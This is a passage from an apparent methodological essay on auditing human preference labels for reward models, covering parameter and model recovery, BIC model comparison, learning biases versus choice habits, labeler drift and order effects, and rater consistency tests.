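A natural response to the last example is to give the labeler model a term for everything, but each new term also has to compete for the same labels. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, measured how quickly this becomes a problem. They studied people who chose between two ways of splitting money with a stranger. Their equations for what a chooser values have up to nine parameters, including self-interest, altruism, dislike of being behind, dislike of being ahead, and exponents that bend these effects as the stakes grow.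 For each number of parameters, they took the best-fitting equation, simulated 73 choosers who played 60 games each, and refitted it. The average correlation between true and recovered parameters was:

| Parameters | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.44 |

The decline is uneven because each column is a different equation, not just the previous one with an added term. The averages also hide large differences between parameters. In the seven-parameter equation, which fitted real people best, the correlation was 0.86 for altruism and 0.37 for the exponent on social comparison. In the six-parameter equation, the correlation for that exponent was 0.05, so its estimates were close to meaningless. An auditor should therefore check recovery for the parameter the decision depends on.

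Poor estimates for individuals can still give a usable average. Stanley and colleagues treated the values fitted to their real participants as the true values, simulated new choices from them and refitted the model. The average estimates for self-interest and altruism were 0.18 standard deviations too low, while the average for dislike of being ahead was almost exactly right. The average exponent on self-interest was 0.31 standard deviations too high. A model that recovers individuals badly may be fine for a company that only wants to know the average position effect across its labelers, but not for one that wants to give some labelers less weight than others.

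Conventions for handling a symmetry can also cause bias. Multiplying all the weights in these equations by a constant barely changes the predicted choices, which made the fitting software stop too early. Stanley and colleagues added a small penalty on large weights to help the software converge, and they note that such a penalty pulls the estimates slightly toward zero. Reward models have the same symmetry, and developers often use similar penalties, so a recovery test can measure the resulting bias.

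Noise makes preferences harder to recover. In a simpler simulation with two preference weights, artificial observers inferred a chooser's altruism from up to 24 choices. Toward the end, their estimates correlated with the chooser's true altruism at 0.93 to 0.95 when the chooser was consistent and at 0.80 to 0.84 when the chooser was erratic.

### When different learning rates give the same labels

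Learning biases can be hard to recover even with a simple model. In *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling*, Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues (2026) model a two-option learning task. They assume that people always decide on the option they currently value more, but that noise sometimes makes their action differ from their decision.

High learning rates are hard to recover in a model of this kind. Suppose a labeler keeps an estimate v, between 0 and 1, of how likely reviewers are to want the longer answer, and always picks the longer answer when v is above 0.5. With learning rate α, feedback in favor of length changes the estimate to (1 − α)v + α, which is at least α. Feedback against length changes it to (1 − α)v, which is at most 1 − α. If α is above 0.5, the labeler therefore follows the latest feedback regardless of earlier feedback. Labelers with α = 0.6 and α = 0.9 make identical choices given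 the same feedback, so their labels cannot be used to tell them apart. Any difference between their estimated learning rates comes from random slips and the fitting method.

In this case the auditor should report only that α is above 0.5. This may be enough, because it already shows that these labelers respond strongly to the latest comment.

### Question sets that turn noise into a taste

Noise can look like a preference, and whether it does may depend on the questions asked. Economists encountered this problem when measuring risk aversion. A common test presents ten choices between a safe payment and a gamble, with the gamble improving from row to row. Suppose that someone who cares only about average winnings should take the safe payment in two rows and the gamble in eight. If they pick the wrong option 20% of the time, they take the safe payment 2 × 0.8 + 8 × 0.2 = 3.2 times on average,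 so they look risk-averse. On a list where they should take the safe payment eight times, the same error rate lowers the average to 6.8, so they look risk-seeking.

*Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability* (Andersson, Holm and colleagues, 2016) showed that real people's random choices can be mistaken for risk preferences. Earlier experiments had found that people with lower scores on cognitive tests were more risk-averse. Andersson and colleagues gave a sample of the Danish population lists of choices that skewed random choices in different directions, and produced both that correlation and its opposite. They concluded that cognitive ability was related to random choosing, not to risk preference. *Parameter Recovery for Decision Modeling Using Choice Data* (Broomell and Bhatia, 2014) made the general point that the set of choices affects how well researchers can estimate a decision model's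 parameters, and offered a way to predict this in advance.

The same can happen with preference labels, particularly because developers usually set β to 1 instead of estimating it. For example, suppose labelers don't care about length. The short answer is better by 1 in 80% of the pairs, the long answer is better by 1 in the other 20%, and the auditor knows these gaps from fact-checking. The labelers are tired, so their true β is 0.5. They pick the long answer 38% of the time when it is worse and 62% of the time when it is better, which is 43% overall.

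With β fixed at 1 and no preference for length, the model predicts that labelers will choose the long answer in 36% of pairs. To close the gap between this prediction and the simulated labels, the fit gives length a weight of about 0.32. If the long answer were better in 80% of pairs instead, the same labelers would produce a fitted weight of about −0.32. The error disappears when the long answer is better in half the pairs.

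Estimating β along with the effect of length solves this, since the known gaps show how reliable the labelers are. A recovery test would have revealed the problem in advance, but only if the auditor simulated labelers with a β other than 1 and kept the company's lopsided mix of pairs.

### Simulated labelers already in use

Reward learning researchers have used simulated labelers with a known reward for years, mostly to compare training methods. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark for simulated robots and other control tasks in which a simulated labeler compares clips of behavior. The labeler can choose noisily, give more weight to the end of a clip, flip some labels by mistake, skip pairs in which both clips are poor, or call similar clips equal. *B-Pref* scores each method by how much true reward the trained agent earns. This score covers the last row of the earlier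 table, but the methods don't have to estimate how often the labeler made mistakes or how much extra weight it gave to the end of a clip.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a similar setup for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, with a large "gold" reward model in place of human labelers. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and then optimized answers against the smaller models. As optimization went on, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold model's scores rose at first and then fell. Measuring that decline with human labelers would have cost more. But the gold model's preferences were the target by definition, so the setup did not test whether labeler bias can be separated from true preferences.

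More recently, *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) varied the bias deliberately. It trained models on a few trusted labels and many labels from an automated teacher, with the teacher's bias set to either 0 or 0.5. The best mixture relied almost entirely on the teacher when it was unbiased and gave the trusted labels more weight when it was biased. The study measured how accurately the trained models predicted preferences, so it shows how bias affects that accuracy but doesn't test whether the bias can be estimated by fitting a model.

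The November 2026 study by Kim and colleagues comes closer to the procedure in cognitive modeling and cites Wilson and Collins for it. Their model assumes that people plan several steps ahead and that the number of steps changes with the situation. One component, the router, estimates how likely each planning depth is in each situation. For each participant, Kim and colleagues treated the fitted model as the truth, used it to simulate behavior on that person's episodes in the same order, and then refitted the router to the simulated behavior.

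The change in planning depth near a vehicle was recovered well. True and recovered values had a rank correlation of 0.90 in the road-crossing game and between 0.72 and 0.84 in three runs of the driving game. For a second measure, how much a person's planning depth varied across situations, the correlation was only 0.59 in the road-crossing game.

Kim and colleagues then simulated people whose mix of planning depths never changed with the situation, so the true values of both measures, change near vehicles and variability, were zero. In the road-crossing game, the median estimated change near vehicles was still 0.18, compared with 0.73 for simulated people whose planning did change. For variability, the estimates were 0.25 and 0.43, so over half of the typical estimate could appear even when the true value was zero. This matters for the study's correlation of about −0.3 between variability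 and anxiety, because the simulated people with no variability produced a correlation of −0.24. Kim and colleagues accordingly say that differences in people's average mix of depths could explain the result. Auditors of preference labels could run the same check by simulating labelers with no length bias and seeing how much length bias the fit still finds.

However, the test doesn't show whether the method can recover what people want, which matters most in an audit, because Kim and colleagues held the reward and the planning policies fixed and refitted only the router. They note that the full pipeline still has to be tested with independently generated behavior.

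### Why success is a best case

Failing a recovery test is strong evidence against a fitting method, because a method that can't recover the right values from labels generated by its own equation is unlikely to recover them from people's labels. Passing is weaker evidence that the method works, because the process behind people's choices is almost certainly more complicated than any equation a researcher would write down. Wilson and Collins offer no fix for this and advise modesty in presenting results.

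A model can pass a test on simulated labelers and still give wrong estimates for real ones, even if the two groups differ only slightly. Suppose the auditor has added the missing position term for the earlier pair, which has a true gap of 1 and a position effect of 1. If all the simulated labelers have the same position effect, the fit returns exactly 1 for both, given enough labels. But suppose half of the real labelers have a position effect of 2 and the other half have none, so the average is still 1. Then 84% choose A when it comes first and 50% choose it when it comes second. The fit returns 0.84 for both the gap and the position effect, which is 16% too low.

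The auditor can catch this error by simulating labelers who differ from each other and fitting the model that assumes they don't. The same approach works for other suspected problems, such as labelers tiring during a shift or clicking the first answer without reading. Each simulation shows how wrong the fit would be if real labelers had the problem, but not whether they do.

Simulation also cannot test the exclusion assumptions. In the earlier example, splitting length's effect into 0.3 of value and 0.5 of bias depended on assuming that padding has no value. An auditor who simulates these labelers has to choose a value for padding. If the auditor chooses zero, the fit recovers 0.3 and 0.5 perfectly. The fit would produce the same split for real labelers who simply enjoy long answers, padding included, even though the whole effect would then be value.

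## Testing whether the right account of the labeler can be picked out

Parameter recovery assumes that the labeler model has the right form. It can show whether a fit returns the right size for a position effect, but the real labelers may have no position effect and instead tend to repeat their previous choice. Model recovery tests whether the labels are enough to identify which of several models produced them. It is standard in cognitive modeling, but nobody seems to have published such a test for preference labels yet.

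### From the confusion matrix to the inversion matrix

Wilson and Collins demonstrate the test with five models of a person playing the two slot machines from their parameter-recovery example:

| Model | How the person chooses | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random responding | At random, perhaps favoring one machine | 1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Repeats a choice after a reward and switches after a failure, with some slips | 1 |
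| Rescorla-Wagner | Learns the value of each machine and usually picks the better one | 2 |
| Choice kernel | Repeats recent choices regardless of reward | 2 |
| Combined | Learns values and also repeats recent choices | 4 |

They drew parameter values at random, simulated 1,000 choices from a model, fitted all five models to those choices and noted which one fitted best. They did this 100 times.

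A model with more parameters will almost always fit better, so the comparison needs a penalty for complexity. Wilson and Collins use the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = −2 ln L + k ln T

Here L is the likelihood of the choices at the best-fitting parameter values, k is the number of parameters and T is the number of choices. The comparison selects the model with the lowest BIC. With 1,000 choices, each parameter adds ln(1,000), or 6.9 points, to the BIC. The combined model's penalty is therefore 20.7 points larger than that of random responding, and it has the lower BIC of the two only if its better predictions of the choices reduce its BIC by more than that.

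The results go into a confusion matrix, which has a row for each model that produced data and a column for each model that fitted best. The random-responding model always fitted best on data it had produced, but the combined model did so only 30% of the time.

With real data, we know which model fitted best and want to know which one produced the choices. The inversion matrix gives the probability that each model produced them, given which one fitted best. If all five models are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule amounts to dividing each entry in the confusion matrix by its column total. The probability that the best-fitting model produced the data is only 54% when that model is random responding, but 97% when it is the combined model.

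The column totals explain why the two matrices look contradictory. Random responding is assigned 100% of its own data plus about 85 percentage points from the other four rows, so its own data make up 100/185, or 54%, of its column total. The combined model is assigned 30% of its own data and only about 1 point from the other rows.

Most of these errors come from noise. Many of the simulated players had an inverse temperature near zero, and a player with β = 0.1 who knows both machines perfectly still picks the better one only 51.5% of the time. A random-guessing model predicts such a player about as well and has fewer parameters. When Wilson and Collins raised every inverse temperature by 1, the models became much easier to tell apart. The simulated labelers should therefore be about as noisy as the real ones, as with parameter recovery.

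Suppose an auditor has two labeler models, pure noise and drift (the labeler's standards change over time). In simulations, comparing the models always recognizes pure noise but mistakes drift for noise 60% of the time. If the two are equally likely beforehand, a verdict of "noise" is right with probability 1/(1 + 0.6), or 62.5%, while a verdict of "drift" is always right because noise is never mistaken for drift. If the auditor has reason to think that 80% of labelers drift, a verdict of "noise" is right only 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6), or 29%, of the time, so most labelers judged to be noisy are actually drifting.

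In *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task*, Garrido-Pérez, Lemoine and colleagues (2025) fitted several versions of a learning model to data from 23 people. BIC favored two simplified versions, while the Akaike information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters less, favored the full one. Their confusion matrix showed that the comparison often selected a simplified version when the full model had generated the data, so they chose the full model and also reported results for the others. They added response times, hoping this would help tell the versions apart, but it made the parameter estimates much more reliable while improving model recovery only a little. An auditor therefore can't assume that data which improve one test will improve the other.

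### A learning bias that may be a habit

Psychologists have long had a dispute of this kind over learning biases. Many experiments have found asymmetric learning rates, with people learning more from good outcomes than from bad ones. But people also tend to repeat their past choices whatever the outcome, and this tendency, called perseverance, can look much like asymmetric learning.

Suppose someone values an option at 0.5, chooses it twice, and gets a reward of 1 and then nothing. With a learning rate of 0.3 for both outcomes, the value rises to 0.65 and then falls to 0.455, so the option looks slightly worse than at the start. If the rate for bad outcomes is 0.1, the value falls from 0.65 to 0.585, and the person is more likely to choose the option again. A person with equal learning rates and a habit of repeating choices may also be more likely to choose it again.

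Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, model the habit with a choice trace C for each option. After every choice, the trace of the chosen option moves a fraction τ of the way toward 1, and the trace of the other option moves the same fraction of the way toward 0. The log-odds of a choice is then

β × (difference in value) + φ × (difference in trace)

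where φ is the strength of the habit. In their simulations, τ was 0.4 and φ was 1.5. Three choices of the same option in a row raise its trace from 0 to 0.4, 0.64 and 0.78, so if the other option's trace is still 0, the person will choose the same option again 76% of the time even when the two are equally valuable.

The test used 100 simulated datasets for each type of person. When the simulated people had equal learning rates and a habit, a model that didn't allow for a habit estimated unequal learning rates. When they had unequal learning rates and no habit, a model that allowed a habit but not unequal learning rates estimated a habit. A hybrid model that allowed both recovered the right explanation in each case.

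Sugawara and Katahira then ran the experiment online with 143 people. Participants saw only the outcome of the option they chose in one condition, and the outcomes of both options in the other. Under the model without a habit, participants in both conditions seemed to show the usual bias of learning more from outcomes that supported their choice. Under the hybrid model, the bias was not statistically significant in either condition (p = 0.59 and p = 0.36).

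The result depended on how many past choices the habit reflected. When the habit in the hybrid model depended only on the latest choice, the fit still showed a learning bias. Palminteri and colleagues had earlier tested a habit this short and rejected it in favor of asymmetric learning, which may be why they missed the longer habit.

Sugawara and Katahira got mixed results when they reanalyzed older data to allow for a habit. In the data from Palminteri and colleagues, with 20 people per condition, the bias disappeared when people saw one outcome and shrank a great deal when they saw both. In a dataset from Niv and colleagues, 16 people had seemed to learn more from disappointing outcomes, and this bias remained. Sugawara and Katahira suggest that the forced choices in that experiment may have weakened any habit. Neither explanation is right for every task, so results from slot machines can't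 show which one applies to labelers.

A reply, *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2023), reanalyzed nine experiments with 363 people. Adding the longer habit to the model made the learning bias significantly smaller, but the bias remained in most of the experiments and when all nine were taken together.

But the hybrid model is itself biased, according to Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2025) in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*. They fitted data from the participants in ten experiments with a model that allowed a habit but forced the learning rates to be equal, then used it to simulate 1,001 new datasets per participant. The simulated data contained no learning bias, but fitting the hybrid model to them still produced an apparent bias in nearly every experiment. The hybrid model underestimated the habit and attributed the remaining repetition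 to biased learning.

A common fitting method that pulls the estimated habit toward zero caused part of the problem. Without it, the false bias was smaller, but in one typical design it disappeared only at about 7,000 choices per person, while experiments usually collect 200 to 400. Recruiting more people would not solve this, because the individual errors are in the same direction and do not average out.

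Vidal-Perez and colleagues propose comparing the bias found in real people with the false bias found in simulated people. The bias passed this test in five of the ten experiments when it was measured as the difference between the two learning rates, compared with six under the older method. It passed in four when it was measured relative to the size of the rates, compared with eight under the older method. Across all the experiments, the bias was still larger than habit alone would produce (p < 0.001). So the learning bias is probably real, but some of the individual findings are unreliable.

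An auditor can use the same test. If a model estimates that labelers learn more from approval than from correction, the auditor should simulate labelers who have habits but learn equally from both, fit the same model to the simulated data, and check how much asymmetry it estimates.

### Learning that slows down

The models above assume that a person's learning rates stay constant, which is doubtful for anyone new to a task. Harada (2020), in *Learning From Success or Failure?*, gave 113 students a card game with 100 choices among four decks. In a model with constant learning rates and a term for repeated choices, the estimated learning rate was higher for good outcomes than for bad ones. When Harada let the rates rise and fall with the size of recent surprises, the difference disappeared (p = 0.94). However, the time-varying model was not clearly better overall, since each model fitted some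 participants better.

*Bias or Optimality?* (Godara, 2025) shows how an ideal learner can appear biased. Someone who starts with no idea how often an option pays off, and updates by Bayes' rule, should have a learning rate of 1/(t + 3) after t outcomes. The first outcome moves the estimate a third of the way toward what happened, and the tenth moves it a twelfth of the way. Good and bad outcomes count equally throughout. But when Godara simulated such learners and fitted a model with constant rates, the fitted model showed the same biases that psychologists find in people. This happens because a learner whose rate falls switches options less and less, and a model with constant rates can reproduce this only by giving less weight to outcomes that favor switching.

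People may still be biased, but the usual evidence can't distinguish a learning bias from a learning rate that falls with experience. A new labeler should pay close attention to the first few comments from reviewers, and an experienced one has less to learn from each comment. An auditor who fits a model with constant learning rates could mistake this sensible behavior for a learning bias, and adjusting the later labels to remove the supposed bias would make them worse.

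### Candidate models for labelers

Model recovery is limited to the models the auditor thinks of, so Wilson and Collins advise including every serious explanation and giving each a fair chance. The proposed set below adapts ideas from cognitive modeling to preference labels. Each model changes the log-odds of choosing an answer in the Bradley-Terry formula.

| Candidate | What determines the log-odds | What would reveal it |
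|---|---|---|
| Stable values with noise | β times the reward gap, and nothing else | No pattern in the labels beyond the quality of the answers |
| Position effect | Adds a constant for the answer shown first | Choices change when the order is swapped |
| Drift | The weight on length, or β, changes over time | Early and late labels differ, whatever reviewers said |
| Asymmetric learning | Adds a running estimate of what reviewers want, with separate rates for approval and correction | Choices shift after comments, and more after approvals |
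| Repetition | Adds a trace of the labeler's recent choices | Choices resemble recent ones, whatever reviewers said |
| Hidden groups | Each labeler has one of several sets of values | Labelers differ from each other but are steady themselves |

Repetition is harder to define for a labeler than for a slot-machine player, because the labeler sees new options every time. A labeler can repeat only a choice of screen side or of a type of answer, such as the longer one. If the software randomizes the order, a habit of clicking the left side is easy to separate from a preference for length, but a habit of choosing the longer answer is much harder to separate from having learned that reviewers like long answers.

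Labelers can also have several of these traits at once. The five additions to the basic model can be combined in 32 ways, which is a lot of models to fit if each is a large neural network. It seems reasonable to start with the single candidates, the full combination, and a hybrid of learning and repetition, since psychologists have found that pair hardest to separate. The learning model should also have a version in which the rates fall with experience.

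The test may also need a second model of noise. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic noise estimation*, model people who switch between being engaged and choosing at random. In simulations with long lapses, a model with constant noise overestimated the noise in engaged periods and recovered the learning rate less accurately. Allowing for lapses significantly improved the fit on two of four real datasets.

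### Why the order of the labels matters

Standard reward model training treats every label as an independent comparison, so shuffling the dataset does not change the fit. But drift, learning and repetition all make a label depend on what came before it, so a fit that ignores order cannot detect them.

Suppose labelers judge 100 pairs that are equal except for length, and a reviewer comments on every label, approving half of them at random. The percentages below are what we would expect on average:

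| Labeler | Picks the long answer | Same type as previous label | Same type as ten labels earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Picks long answers for 50 pairs, then short ones | 50% | 99% | 89% |
| Repeats the previous type 80% of the time | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Repeats it 95% of the time after approval and 65% after correction | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| One of two people, who always pick long and always pick short | 50% for the two together | 100% | 100% |

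A standard reward model would estimate that length has no effect in every row. Most of the rows can be distinguished using the order of the labels and the labelers' identities. Repetition fades within a few labels, while drift is still visible ten labels later.

We can tell the third and fourth labelers apart only if we also look at the comments, and even then it takes a lot of data. An auditor could use BIC to compare a model with one repetition rate to a model with separate rates after approval and correction. For the fourth labeler, it takes roughly 20 comments before BIC is more likely than not to select the right model, and with 50 comments it is right about 80% of the time. If reviewers check one label in twenty, 50 comments correspond to a thousand labels from one person. Most people probably react much less strongly to approval than this labeler does, so detecting their reaction would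 take even more data.

Models designed for crowdsourced labels often assume that annotators' answers are independent once the correct label is known. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) reviews this standard model and describes two extensions. In one, the correct label depends on that of the previous item, and the other groups annotators with similar training. Neither extension represents an annotator whose own judgment changes.

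Treating the remaining noise as independent is also questionable. *Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that the variation in people's judgments is correlated over long stretches, so a person whose estimate is too high now is likely to be too high next time. A labeler with stable values could therefore appear to drift or repeat. The auditor can check how often this happens by adding correlated noise to the simulated labelers in the first row of the candidate table.

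Time stamps might help show why a labeler repeats choices. *From single decisions to sequential choice patterns* reanalyzed choices between small early payments and larger later ones, and found that people repeated their previous choice more often when the pause between choices was short. The effect was fairly small (d = 0.40). If labelers behave the same way, a habit of repeating should weaken after a break, while something they learned from a reviewer should mostly persist.

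### Evidence from annotation work

There is good evidence that annotators' labels depend on the order in which they see items. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for correlations between successive labels in three crowdsourced datasets. They found that a label sometimes made the same label more likely on the next item and sometimes less likely. Beck, Eckman and colleagues, in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, also found that annotators' judgments changed with item order.

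The effects that push labels apart are a problem for the candidate set, because a model of repetition would need a negative φ to describe them. One possible explanation is contrast with recent items, which is different from a habit of avoiding the last label. An annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) felt more sensitive to objectivity after several highly subjective texts in a row, and tended to score the next texts as less subjective, though this is one person's impression.

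Contrast effects may bias comparisons less than they bias ratings. If a terrible pair makes the next two answers both look better, much of the effect cancels when the labeler chooses between them. It would not cancel when a labeler decides whether a single answer meets a standard, so the anchor labels described earlier may need more protection from order effects than ordinary preference labels do.

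The arrangement of the questions also affects the labels. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites an experiment in which annotators marked 40.0% of tweets as offensive when they judged hate speech and offensive language on one screen, but 33.8% under another arrangement of the same two questions. An auditor comparing labels from before and after an interface change could easily mistake this effect for drift.

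Actual drift may not be gradual. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical device in research papers, annotators could mark items as annoying. One annotator's rate was flat after the first fifth of the items, possibly because the annotator took a while to settle on a standard. Another's rose from 5.6% to 10.0% for papers from 2026, but the whole increase came between two batches labeled on different days. The researchers had also analyzed the first batch before the second was labeled, which is another possible reason for the change. A drift model with a steady slope would fit such a jump poorly, so the auditor should include one that allows jumps between sessions.

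The researchers note that because the items appeared in random order, drift should shift the labels of every kind of item by a similar amount and affect comparisons between kinds less than the overall rate. The same would hold for preference labels if a company mixed topics and models at random instead of finishing one before starting the next.

There is much less evidence on how labelers learn from quality control. No published study seems to have estimated separate learning rates for approval and correction in paid annotators. The closest evidence comes from laboratory tasks. For example, *Disinformation elicits learning biases* gave people feedback from sources of different credibility. Relative to how much they learned overall, people favored positive feedback more when the source was right 50% or 75% of the time than when it was always right. Labelers who consider their reviewers unreliable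 might likewise accept approvals and dismiss corrections, but this is a guess that still needs to be tested on labelers.

### Checking the winner by simulation

Even perfect model recovery shows only that the auditor could identify the right model if it were among the candidates, so the best-fitting candidate may still be wrong. Cognitive modelers therefore add a step called model validation. They simulate new choices from the winning model with its fitted parameters and check whether the simulated people behave like the real ones. *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling* argues that failure to produce the behavior of interest is a reason to reject a model outright, however well it predicts.

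The repetition model in the earlier example from Palminteri and colleagues fails this test, although it fitted better than its rival. It could fit well because ordinary model comparison predicts each choice from the learner's actual earlier choices. Suppose a company tells its reviewers halfway through a project to stop approving padded answers, and labelers gradually learn to choose shorter ones. A repetition model that is given their actual labels will start predicting short answers soon after the labelers start choosing them. If the model has to generate all the labels itself, the change in what reviewers approve has no effect on its choices.

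The auditor should therefore run the model on the labels it generates and supply only inputs that those labels could not have influenced, such as the pairs and the order of the answers. If the model learns from comments, the simulation also needs a rule for how reviewers respond, because reviewers wrote the real comments about labels that real people gave.

A wrong model can also perform too well in simulation. In an example by Wilson and Collins, a simulated learner sees one of three pictures and presses one of three buttons. The first button is right for two of the pictures, the third is right for the remaining one, and the second is never right. One learner ignores the pictures and learns only how often each button is right. Another uses the pictures but chooses more noisily. A model that uses the pictures predicted the first learner's choices better than the second's, because the first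 learner was less noisy. But when Wilson and Collins simulated the model with the parameter values fitted to the first learner, it learned the task better than that learner had, which showed that the model was wrong for that learner.

For preference labels, useful patterns to compare include how often the first answer wins, how often labelers repeat a type of answer after approval and after correction, and how their choices change over a session. The best patterns are ones the auditor did not use to fit the model. Wilson and Collins say there is no rule for how close the match has to be, so the auditor should decide beforehand which patterns matter for the reward model.

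A mismatch can also suggest what the candidate models are missing. Suppose the position model fits best, but its simulated labelers choose the same answer on 70% of repeated pairs, while real labelers do so on 85%. The real labelers may have lasting differences in what they value, or they may remember their earlier answers. The auditor can add both explanations to the candidate set and run model recovery again, checking whether the repeats were far enough apart to distinguish the two explanations.

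## Checking real labels for instability, manipulation and drift

Unlike simulated labelers, who follow an equation the auditor wrote, real labelers may have no opinion about a pair, read the instructions differently from one another, or stop reading halfway through a shift. Comparing real labels with labels simulated from the fitted model (model validation) can show that something is wrong, but only for questions the company has already asked. An auditor can learn more by asking labelers the same questions in a different form, or by altering some labels to see what changes.

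### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI developers have put great effort into combining people's preferences and very little into checking whether the labels contain preferences at all. They sort responses into four kinds. In each example below, one person rated the same chatbot reply more than once on a 100-point scale:

| Kind | What it is | Example | Ratings |
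|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference and answers because the task requires it | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a judgment on the spot from whatever stands out | A noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | The task failed, for example because the person misread it | A reply that only repeated the user's words | 47, 1 |
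| Genuine preference | The person has a real attitude, though perhaps an unsettled one | A reply agreeing with a political statement | 63, 85 |

They recommend leaving out non-attitudes or giving them less weight, asking better questions where preferences are constructed, repairing the task where it caused artifacts, and training on the rest.

They also propose four consistency tests. The auditor can repeat an item later, reword it, reverse the order of the answers, or compare a person's responses to different items that involve the same value. For the first three, the score is the share of items on which the two responses match. On a 100-point scale, responses within 15 points count as a match.

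Ghafouri and colleagues treat self-agreement near 50% on two-way choices as a sign of non-attitudes. This can wrongly flag a labeler who happened to get close pairs, because someone who weakly prefers A and picks it 60% of the time agrees with themselves only 52% of the time. The covariance identity for repeats is safer because it compares each person's agreement with themselves to agreement between different people on the same question.

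### How inconsistent the ratings were

In most preference datasets, no one judges the same thing twice. Ghafouri and colleagues found two that come close to having such repeats: PRISM, in which people rated chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. *PluriHarms* (2026) lists among the dataset's limits that its raters all lived in the United States and that they judged prompts in English, not AI responses.

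The researchers used a language model to find pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. (A wider pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs gives 55%, so the rate depends heavily on which pairs count.)

We would expect many of these differences from a careful rater. About half of the 136 PRISM pairs were different replies to the same prompt, and one reply may have been better. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers expected four of those pairs to differ in harm. Their breakdown implies that in about 106 of the 240 cases, the rater gave the more harmful prompt a clearly higher score.

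The 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, reply and model were all identical are better evidence. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. They selected these cases because the ratings differed, so the counts don't show how common each kind is overall. The classification also depends on their view of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, which follows almost directly from that criterion.

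In three of the PluriHarms pairs, both prompts made the same request in different words, and 16.7% of the ratings on them differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The average rating for the reactor pair fell from 80 to 65, and adding more raters would not remove a shift like that. For a pair about reverse-engineering software, 22% of people changed their rating by more than 30 points, but the changes mostly canceled out, and the averages were 48 and 49. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some raters may reasonably have seen a difference.

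There is less evidence on repeated choices between two answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to repeat 75 comparisons of AI responses after three days. They chose the same response 68% of the time, which is the rate we would expect if they picked the answer they prefer 80% of the time and didn't remember their first choices. When participants had first called a response only slightly better, they chose it again in 17 of 29 cases (59%), which is hard to distinguish from chance in such a small sample. The researchers then tested their models only on pairs where people had called one response much better.

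### What filtering changed

Ghafouri and colleagues also looked at whether inconsistent raters affect the overall verdict on what is harmful. PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so they measured each rater's consistency within themes such as self-harm and privacy, into which AI models had sorted the prompts. For each rater and theme, the researchers divided the variance of the ratings within the theme by the variance of an equal number of that person's ratings chosen at random. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary about as much within the theme as across all prompts.

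On a 100-point scale, the more consistent half of the raters rated harm 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. The researchers also simulated panels of five raters who voted on whether each prompt was harmful. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts and moved the average rating by 13.2 points.

Both figures seem to overstate the effect of filtering. The 13.2 points is the difference between the two halves, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. The 18.6% appears to combine two comparisons. Panels from the consistent half disagreed with panels drawn from everyone on 17 of the dataset's 150 prompts, so keeping only that half changed about 11% of the verdicts. Panels from the inconsistent half disagreed on another 11, which brings the total to 28 prompts, or 18.7%.

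A high ratio also doesn't mean a person would answer differently if asked again. Suppose five prompts about self-harm range from mild to severe. One rater gives all of them 95, and another gives them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. If their other ratings are similarly spread out, the second rater has a much higher ratio and a lower average, but might give the same scores next week. Raters like these could account for some of the link between inconsistency and lower harm ratings.

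Filtering out inconsistent raters could remove values along with noise, even with a perfect measure of consistency. These raters may give lower harm ratings because they are careless, or because they find less content harmful. If they find less content harmful, removing them changes whose values the model learns. Demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, but people with the same traits can still have different values. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering improves the reward model.

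A consistently biased labeler passes every test. Someone who always picks the longer answer will pick it again next week, with different wording and in either order. Someone who takes "helpful" to mean informative when the company meant supportive will be just as consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing labelers and checking whether groups respond differently to the same items. To check for length bias, the auditor still needs pairs with padded answers and an assumption about how much value padding adds.

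Consistency tests are still worth running because the simplest one adds little labeling work. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each labeler's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat, and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. If a labeler gives the same answer 75% of the time, an estimate of that rate from 20 repeats has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. This is precise enough to detect most people who click at random, but not to rank the others.

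### Choices swapped in secret

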